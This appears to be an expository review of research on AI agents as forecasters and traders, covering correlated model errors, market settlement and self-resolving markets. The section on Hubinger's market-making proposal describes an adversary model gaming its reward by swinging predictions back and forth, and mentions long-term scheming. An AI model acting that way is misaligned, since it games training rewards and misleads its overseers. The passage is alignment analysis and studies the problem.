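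The formula comes from survey sampling and assumes that all forecasters have the same error variance and equal weight. If some pairs are more correlated than others, ρ is the average over all pairs. The formula ignores any bias that is the same on every question, and it doesn't predict how often a majority vote will be right. Begin and colleagues use it as a rough guide to markets, where richer agents have more weight, but haven't derived it from the LMSR. But if the agents are equally good and equally correlated, no set of weights beats a plain average, so moving money between them can't raise the ceiling.

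### Ten copies of one model

The honest agents in Begin and colleagues' LMSR market were all copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so ten of them were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. All ten were right, or all ten were wrong, far more often than chance would explain. Adding agents did not help, and the effective number of independent forecasters stayed between 1.41 and 1.48. Accuracy was 67.6% with 5 agents, 68.0% with 10, 66.0% with 20 and 69.6% with 40.

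Begin and colleagues write that their main ten-agent market, which scored 67.6%, failed to match a single agent, which scored 70.2%. But the market's margin of error was 5.2 points, so the two results are statistically indistinguishable, and the experiment shows neither a benefit nor any harm from the market.

The agents saw the current price before they answered. Following it could explain some of the correlation but not most of it, because copies of Llama that answered separately still had a correlation of 0.59.

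Begin and colleagues also compared four model families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM. The correlation averaged 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. At 0.40, ten agents are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, but only if all ten come from different families. In a group of five Llama and five Qwen agents, 20 of the 45 pairs are copies of the same model, so the average correlation would be about 0.52 and the group would be equivalent to about 1.7 independent forecasters.

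All four models were small (7 to 9 billion parameters). The questions also target common misconceptions, which models trained on the same human writing are especially likely to share, so the correlation may be lower on ordinary questions.

### What preference training does

Developers usually train a chat model first to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then to favor the kinds of answers that raters preferred. Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to this last stage, preference training. They compared checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from before and after that stage.

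| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Princeton's Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

Each later checkpoint is the earlier one plus preference training, so this is good evidence that the training made copies of these models make the same mistakes more often. The Princeton result is the least informative because that model was barely better than guessing before the training, and copies that guess will make different mistakes.

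These comparisons are all between copies of one model, so they measure how consistently a model repeats its own mistakes. Preference training can raise that consistency just by making a model's answers less random. The results don't show whether it also makes models from different developers more alike.

In a test closer to that question, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used another form of preference training to teach three different small models to judge which of two responses was better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that the average correlation among the models' errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The experiment doesn't settle the question, because the training lasted only 100 steps and the direction of the change depended on which models were included.

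### Models from different developers

The largest survey is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which covers more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. On a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

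Random choice is a low standard, because even unrelated models would tend to pick the more tempting wrong answers. These percentages aren't correlations, so they can't go into the formula above. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after allowing for shared developers and, where known, shared architectures. If this continues, models' errors will become less varied as the models improve.

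Recent models fit the pattern. Hossain and colleagues had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth only about 1.4 independent judges. Five small open models were right only 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of the difference in correlation, since they make every accurate model look wrong on the same pairs.

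*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) shows how much correlated errors can weaken a majority vote. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model. If the errors had been independent, it would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. The answer key was the majority opinion of 100 people, so some of these errors may be reasonable disagreements.

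### Correlated errors in forecasts

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast real events, using 568 settled questions from Metaculus. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro reports that the three models are equivalent to about 1.3 independent forecasters, but the formula, 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), gives 1.18.

The error correlation of 0.77 overstates how similar the models' judgments are. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters each pick a random number between 40% and 60% for every question. If half the events happen, both forecasts are far too low on those questions and far too high on the rest. Their errors have a correlation of about 0.99, although their forecasts are unrelated. The effective number therefore doesn't show that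 the models reason alike, but it is still a fair guide to how much averaging helps, because averaging can't remove uncertainty about the outcome.

All three models also overestimated the chance of Yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The correlation doesn't reflect this shared bias. Averaging the forecasts doesn't remove it, but recalibration can if the bias is the same on new questions.

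An operator normally needs questions with known answers to measure any of this. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to predict shared failures without them. They collected 38 models' responses to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed pairs of responses together with a file-compression program. Pairs with similar structure compress to a smaller size. To control for length and choice of characters, they repeated the comparison with each response's characters shuffled.

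Models whose responses differed more by this measure were less likely to share wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, even after Tieman and Markou controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average correlation was a modest −0.22. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions by majority vote, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups chosen at random.

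### Whether human traders are more independent

People also read the same news and copy each other. In *Wisdom of crowds*, Reia and Fontanari (2020) studied professional economic forecasters surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia. The group's average beat most of its members in fewer than 70% of forecasts, while the averages of simulated crowds of unbiased forecasters did so almost every time.

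Two studies compare people with AI models, but neither comparison is reliable. Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the AI panel. But Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing from a pool of human answers, and used the majority of those same answers as the answer key. Spiro cites an earlier estimate that the correlation between human forecasters' errors is 0.1 to 0.3. That estimate can be compared with the models' 0.77 only if the earlier researchers calculated it the same way on similar questions.

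The evidence on traders is mostly about copying. *Beyond Profit Rankings* (Jia, 2026) describes investors who find profitable Polymarket accounts in the public records and repeat their trades. Professional traders and automated accounts also appear to follow the bets of likely insiders, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*. Prices on different platforms also move together, so Crane and Strumpf warn against treating agreement among Kalshi, Polymarket, Betfair and bookmakers as four independent observations.

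None of this gives a value of ρ for human traders. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) comes closest in scale, with 1.14 billion Polymarket records. It found that large bettors on Trump and large bettors on Harris spread their other bets over similar subjects, but this doesn't show whether they made the same mistakes. A trade shows only that someone thought the price was too high or too low, so researchers would also need traders' stated probabilities. Dana and colleagues collected such probabilities for a different purpose.

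AI models can agree without copying each other. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports that language models gave matching stock-trading signals even though the researchers asked each one separately. Hiding the models' answers from each other therefore isn't enough to make those answers independent.

### How well the remedies work

Begin and colleagues tried several ways to make agents differ. The third and fourth rows of the table come from ten-agent markets, and the other rows come from separate tests.

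| Change | Correlation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.0 | 0.65 → 0.54 | 69.5% → 69.3% |
| Temperature raised from 0.7 to 1.5 | 0.65 → 0.21 | 69.5% → 61.9% |
| A different temperature for each agent | 0.60 → 0.45 | 70.4% → 66.0% |
| A different role for each agent | 0.60 → 0.44 | 70.4% → 73.2% |
| Different model families | 0.68 → 0.40 | No figure for a mixed market |

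A lower correlation between forecasters is useful only if the group's forecast improves. Raising a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, lowers the correlation mainly by adding new mistakes. In the example with a shared variance of 70 and an individual variance of 30, raising the individual variance to 130 lowers the correlation from 0.7 to 0.35. The ceiling doubles from 1.4 to 2.9 forecasters, but each forecaster is worse and the shared error is as large as before.

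Roles such as "skeptic" and "domain expert" lowered the correlation about as much as mixed temperatures did, apparently without hurting accuracy. But the margins of error in the market tests were 3.5 to 5.9 points, so neither change in accuracy is reliable.

Using models from different families addresses shared errors more directly, but Kohli's panel, with models from seven developers, was still worth at most about 2.6 independent votes. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature to 0.5 made almost no difference to that panel. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. More sophisticated voting formulas closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

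Some models add more variety than others. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, looked for the best way to choose five forecasts per question from five models, using 113 questions from a Metaculus tournament. The best combination had two forecasts from a model trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. On a scale where 50% forecasts score 0 and perfect ones score 100, leaving out Grok 4 lowered the score by about 1.7 points. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. Grok 4 was the third most accurate model on its own, but its forecasts were less like the rest. Aitchison and colleagues chose and scored the combinations on the same questions, so some of the difference may be luck.

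Variety can't make up for poor judgment. When Hossain and colleagues added five weak judges to six strong ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. But GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3% without the others.

Human forecasts are another source of variety. *TimeSeek* (2026) compared the sizes of ten AI models' errors with the size of the market price's error and found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.41. This may help explain why Alur and colleagues got better forecasts in busy markets by averaging their system's forecasts with the market price.

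The operator can also give agents different evidence. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, gave three copies of GPT-5.4 mini up to 20 documents on each of 250 Polymarket questions. Each copy read the most relevant half and a separate share of the rest. The agents then exchanged arguments and the documents they cited, but not their probabilities. Their average forecast had a Brier score of 0.165. When every agent read everything and saw the others' probabilities, the score was worse, at 0.182, and the agents' errors became almost perfectly correlated after discussion.

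Hiding the probabilities may have mattered as much as dividing the documents. When every agent read all the documents and saw the others' arguments but not their probabilities, the score on these questions was also 0.165. On a second set of 231 questions, dividing the documents did help, with a score of 0.221 against 0.243. Giving agents different tools, such as separate search engines, might have a similar effect, but none of these studies tested that.

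Li and colleagues' agents could send each other documents. In a market without messages, they would have to infer the documents' contents from prices, which Galanis's agents often failed to do. Dividing the evidence among agents could then leave each one less informed without benefiting the group.

### Copies and complete sets of traders

The proofs about logical inductors don't assume that traders make independent mistakes. The traders include every efficiently computable strategy, so if most traders share a misconception that a fast program could detect, some other trader bets against them until the price changes.

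If ten copies of a model are all 90% sure of a wrong answer, they buy it until its price reaches 0.90 or their money runs out, and none of them has a reason to sell. Their losses don't make the market more accurate either. Kelly bettors with identical beliefs don't trade with each other, so their shares of the wealth stay the same however often they are all wrong.

Adding one better trader can fix this in time. Suppose 999 copies and one different trader start with equal money and all bet by the Kelly rule. Beygelzimer and colleagues proved a bound which implies that the market's total log loss can exceed the newcomer's by at most log 1,000 (about 6.9), however many questions there are. A plain average would always give the newcomer a thousandth of the weight. The newcomer could be a simple program that bets according to how often the copies have been right before.

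But a market rewards traders for accuracy, not independence. If the newcomer is as accurate as the copies but makes unrelated mistakes, the best average of their forecasts would give it about half the weight, because the 999 copies amount to little more than one forecaster. In the market, its weight would tend to stay near a thousandth, because it would make no steady gain from its bets. The operator could correct this by dividing the starting money equally among model families instead of among agents.

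## How to pay traders when the answer stays unknown

A better-informed trader can take money from mistaken ones only after somebody decides who was right. Until then, a contract is worth whatever another trader will pay for it. Suppose a contract that will never settle trades at 70 cents, and one trader has excellent evidence that the event did not happen. Selling at 70 cents brings a profit only if the price later falls, which depends on other traders rather than on the event. Traders therefore have no financial reason to move the price toward the truth.

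### Sentences that nobody can prove or refute

Logical inductors face this problem with sentences that their axioms neither prove nor refute. The theory counts a trader's holdings in every plausible world, which keeps the price of such a sentence away from $0 and $1. If the price fell toward zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. It would never spend more than $1 in total, but its gains would grow without limit in the worlds where the sentence is true. Those worlds stay plausible because the deductive process never refutes the sentence, so the trader would exploit the market.

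This strategy fails if the price stays at 30 cents, or at 60. A trader who buys at 30 cents risks another 30 cents with every share, and the worlds where the sentence is false stay plausible forever. Traders can still make the price consistent with other prices. For example, the prices of the sentence and its negation must approach a total of $1, but 30 and 70 cents satisfy this as well as 60 and 40. The calibration theorem doesn't constrain the price further, because it applies only to sentences that the deductive process eventually settles.

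### How real markets settle

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that an internal team at Kalshi checks outcomes against sources named in advance, such as official statistics, and a committee decides ambiguous cases. Polymarket uses a separate system called UMA, in which somebody proposes an outcome and puts down a deposit. The proposal becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set period of between two hours and two days. Only about 1.5% of proposals are challenged. A dispute can go to a vote among owners of UMA's digital tokens, and those who own more tokens get more votes.

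Most challenges seem to be routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half arose because somebody had proposed an outcome too early. But the voting rule doesn't reward truth directly. Votes are secret until the end and those who vote with the minority pay a penalty, as DL News explains, so each voter does best by predicting the majority. Voters can usually expect others to choose the true answer, but those who expect large owners to back a wrong one have a reason to follow them. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, five accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes and 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide the result.

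One dispute concerned whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between May 22 and June 30, 2025. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that traders exchanged over $200 million on the question. Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, but others disagreed because it lacked a tie or matching pieces. People proposed both Yes and No, and challengers disputed both. The token holders voted for No, and angry traders complained that a few large holders had too much power. UMA's co-founder, Hart Lambur, denied that anyone had manipulated the vote.

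Traders in this market had to predict both what Zelenskyy would wear and how voters would define a suit. A year later, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as the "permanent" end to hostilities that the contract required, according to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

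A vote can settle a market wrongly even when the question is clearly worded. Liu and colleagues report that a March 2025 market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April settled as Yes, although the two countries had not reached a qualifying agreement. The market had about $7 million in trading. They point out that an attacker could buy shares in the losing outcome for almost nothing and then try to win the vote. At 2 cents each, a million shares cost $20,000 and pay $1 million if the attacker succeeds.

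Their remedy requires voters to put up enough money that an attacker would lose more than the false result could bring in. Anyone can appeal to a trusted reviewer, who takes money from those who voted for a wrong answer. In a simulation based on Polymarket's records, with mid-range assumptions about the cost of checking, 99% of the markets the system accepted needed rewards of about $120 or less to attract enough voters. The remedy would discourage bribery, but the reviewer would still have to decide what counts as a suit.

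### AI systems as settlers

An operator with thousands of questions may want AI systems to settle them. Wen and colleagues asked five models to decide 259 disputed Polymarket questions using only information from before the final decision. The best, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA's result 89.6% of the time. That figure doesn't measure accuracy, because a model that made the same mistakes as UMA's voters would score well.

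In May 2026, Kota tested DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model on 1,189 settled Kalshi questions. All three models read the same search results for each question, and Kota graded their answers against Kalshi's decisions.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Each model alone | 81.2% to 82.4% |
| Majority vote on separate answers | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by the models' confidence | 83.4% |
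| Vote after the models read each other's reasoning | 76.1% |

Answering No every time would have scored 59%. The weighted vote got only about 12 more questions right than the best single model, because the models often made the same mistakes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.60, which makes three models equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

Discussion changed 88 individual answers, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That net loss of two answers can't explain why deliberation scored seven percentage points lower, which Kota blames on confident models that talked others out of correct answers. The deliberating models must have started with worse answers, perhaps because Kota gave them different instructions. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether discussion itself does harm.

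Many mistakes came from missing evidence. One question was whether the S&P 500 stock index would rise above 6,699.99 during a period that had already ended. The index had done so, but the search returned only old forecasts. All three models answered No because they had no report of the rise, so neither a vote nor a debate among them could have corrected the mistake.

The separate models all agreed, with high average confidence, on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. When they split two to one, the majority was right only 57.8% of the time. An operator could let the models settle the first group and send the rest to people.

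Settlement errors also change what a price means. If the settler is wrong a fraction e of the time in both directions, a contract on an event with probability q is worth

q × (1 − e) + (1 − q) × e

If the settler's error rate is e = 0.17, a contract on an event that is 95% likely is worth only 80 cents. A worse problem arises if the traders and the settler are copies of one model, because traders who share the settler's mistakes earn money by repeating them.

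### Betting on an evaluator's conclusion

Some questions have no official source for the answer, but a good researcher could answer them with careful work. An operator can pay traders based on the researcher's conclusions, and can save money by checking only a random sample of questions. If the operator checks one question in ten and multiplies the payments on it by ten, each forecast earns as much on average as if the operator had checked every question. This works only if traders don't know which questions the operator will check.

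In one small experiment, Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher who checks factual claims in books, chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialization in Western Europe. She spent three minutes on each to give a first estimate of its accuracy. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude about each claim after about 45 minutes of research. The organizers then picked eight claims at random, and she spent six hours investigating them.

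The average forecast of 19 people interested in forecasting had a logarithmic score of about −0.5, where 0 is perfect. That is roughly the score for giving a 70% chance to an event that happens. Van Nostrand's first estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5% chance. A group of paid online workers did about as badly as she did.

The forecasts therefore predicted Van Nostrand's conclusions well, but they didn't save money. Counting everyone's time, a forecast from the 19 people cost about 20% more than asking her directly. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a smaller group might have been cheaper. The experiment had only eight checked claims and one evaluator. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' evidence, without their numbers, before she reached her verdicts, so the forecasters may have influenced the verdicts they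 were predicting.

These forecasters earn money for predicting the evaluator, even when they know the evaluator is wrong. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 60%, but the evaluator trusts an unreliable historian and will say 80%. Under a squared-error rule, an honest forecast of 60% gets a penalty of 0.04 and a forecast of 80% gets none. If forecasters can send evidence to the evaluator, they also have a reason to leave out whatever contradicts their forecasts. An operator could have a second evaluator recheck a random sample of verdicts, but this doesn't help if both evaluators have the same bias.

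### Markets that settle on their own last forecast

It would be cheaper to do without an evaluator and pay traders according to the market's final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that an ordinary market settled this way would be a bubble, because its contracts would have no value apart from what traders expect each other to pay. Researchers once settled a market on scientific replications at its final prices because the replications took too long. But the traders had expected to be paid according to the replication results, so this doesn't show that the idea works.

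Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that avoids this objection under certain conditions. Agents arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts, has a private signal of its own and reports a probability once. After every report, the market closes with a small fixed probability. Let r be the last report. An agent that moved the forecast from p to q receives

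b × [r log(q/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))]

The last k agents receive a flat fee instead. The market ends at a random point, so agents can't know whether they are among the last k, and each has a reason to forecast carefully.

The formula is the LMSR, except that a Yes share pays r dollars, where r is the last report, instead of $1 or nothing. With b = $100, an agent that moves the forecast from 0.50 to 0.70 gains about $25 if the last report is 0.90 and loses about $17 if it is 0.40.

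An honest agent that thinks the chance is 70% also expects the last report to be 70% on average, because it can't tell which way later evidence will point. But it might gain by exaggerating. Later agents would treat the exaggeration as evidence, and the formula pays more for agreement on a confident forecast than on an uncertain one. Srinivasan and colleagues solve this by making sure that the last agent has seen enough later signals to outweigh any single lie. Honesty is the best policy, provided everyone else is honest, if

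k > log[ (1 − 2η) × log((1 − η)/η) / (8τ²η³(1 − η)³) ] / (−log(1 − δ))

Here η is a lower limit on the probability of any signal, whether the true answer is Yes or No. The strength of a signal is the logarithm of how many times more likely it is under Yes than under No, and τ is the smallest gap in strength between two signals an agent might receive. The number δ measures how informative the least informative agent's signals are. It equals 1 minus the sum, over that agent's possible signals, of the square root of the product of the signal's probabilities under Yes and under No.

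If every agent has a simple Yes-or-No signal that is right 70% of the time, the formula requires k to be at least 6. Finer signals require a much larger k. Suppose four possible signals have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% if the answer is Yes, and the reverse if it is No. Then k must be at least 53, partly because an agent can pass off one signal as a slightly stronger one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a smaller k might be enough. A market of ten agents could not meet the requirement of 53, because all ten would receive the flat fee.

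The proof also assumes that agents are perfectly rational, don't mind risk, start with the same beliefs and have signals that are independent once the true answer is fixed. Even then, honesty is only one equilibrium. In another, everyone repeats the same forecast whatever they know, although this earns them nothing. Everyone swapping Yes and No is also an equilibrium. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test the market with people or AI agents.

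Agents in this market earn money for predicting the last report, which is a good substitute for the truth only if later agents bring independent evidence, and copies of one model may not. Suppose copies have raised the price of a false claim to 0.90, and a better-informed agent lowers it to 0.20. If the copies ignore that trade and the last report is 0.90, the better-informed agent loses about $115. In a market that settled on the truth, it would have gained about $208 from the same trade.

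### Market making as a form of debate

*AI safety via market making* (Hubinger, 2020) proposes a method that uses arguments to move a price. One AI model sets the price by predicting the probability that a person will answer Yes to a question after hearing all the relevant arguments. A second model, the adversary, writes an argument intended to move that prediction as far as possible. The first model reads the argument and predicts again, and the two repeat this until the prediction stops changing. The person then reads the arguments and answers. Training rewards the first model for predictions close to the person's final belief and the adversary for how far each argument moves the prediction.

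For example, the first model may at first predict a 70% chance that the person will call 2,047 prime. The adversary points out that 2,047 is 23 × 89, and the prediction falls almost to zero. After enough training, the first model should predict a chance near zero from the start. The developer then keeps the first model and discards the adversary. In Hubinger's analogy, the first model is a market maker and the adversary is a trader who profits by moving the price.

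The adversary must care only about its current move. Otherwise it could reveal evidence for each side in turn, moving the prediction from 50% to 90%, then to 10% and back to 90%. This would earn five times as much as going straight to 90%. Hubinger thinks developers could check for this kind of planning more easily than for planning across whole debates. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) discusses market making for groups of language models and also expresses hope that it will discourage long-term scheming.

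The first model learns to predict what a person will believe, so it will be wrong whenever false arguments persuade better than true ones. In an experiment by Carro and colleagues, people chose the true statement only 57.6% of the time after reading a debate. A model that predicted those people perfectly would have given the wrong answer about two times in five. Hubinger suggests letting the adversary expose lies by questioning earlier versions of itself and inspecting their reasoning, but this helps only if the adversary finds the lies and the person accepts the correction.

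A commenter on the proposal argued that ordinary debate can also handle harder questions than market making can. Suppose the task is to add 1,024 numbers, and the person can check the sum of only two numbers at a time. In a debate, one side states the total and the sums of the two halves. The other side says which half is wrong, and they divide that half again. After about ten steps they reach numbers that the person can check. In market making, the person has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the adversary may need about 1,000 arguments.

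Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the first model's own predictions for the two halves. This works if the model has already learned to answer the simpler questions correctly. But two wrong predictions can support each other. If a model predicts that 2 + 5 = 8, that supports 8 − 5 = 2, which in turn supports the first prediction. Arithmetic problems have an obvious order from simple to hard that prevents this circularity, but many other questions don't.

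### Tasks with quick answers and tasks without them

An operator doesn't need any of these substitutes when a computer can check the answer. Software tests can show within minutes whether a program gives the expected results, and a proof checker can confirm a formal proof. A Kelly bettor typically needs 107 questions to build a tenfold lead over a slightly worse one, and checking the answers at one minute each would take less than two hours.

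Even here, the contract should match what the operator wants to know. A program can pass its tests and still contain errors. A contract on whether somebody will prove a theorem by Friday pays nothing if the theorem is true but nobody finds a proof in time. If the answer already exists and is easy to check, the operator can check it without a market. A market is more useful before the work begins, for example to decide which of several approaches to a proof should get a week of computing.

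Long-range questions give traders almost no chance to learn. A contract on whether a policy will reduce poverty by 2050 can't reward accurate traders until then, and opening 107 such contracts at once doesn't make any of them settle sooner. Prices on human markets are already less reliable far from settlement, and interest makes the problem worse. If money earns 5% a year elsewhere, a guaranteed dollar in 24 years is worth only 31 cents today, so traders have little reason to push the price above that, even when the outcome is certain. With play money, traders give up no interest, but they still have to wait until the contract settles.

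An operator could test agents on questions that resolve quickly, but the results may be a poor guide to which agents to trust on questions that resolve slowly. An agent that predicts software tests well may know little about poverty, and Le's results suggest that even corrections for calibration transfer poorly between topics.

No future event will settle some questions, such as whether a policy was fair. An operator can instead open a contract on what a particular panel will decide, but people who disagree about fairness will also disagree about who should sit on the panel.
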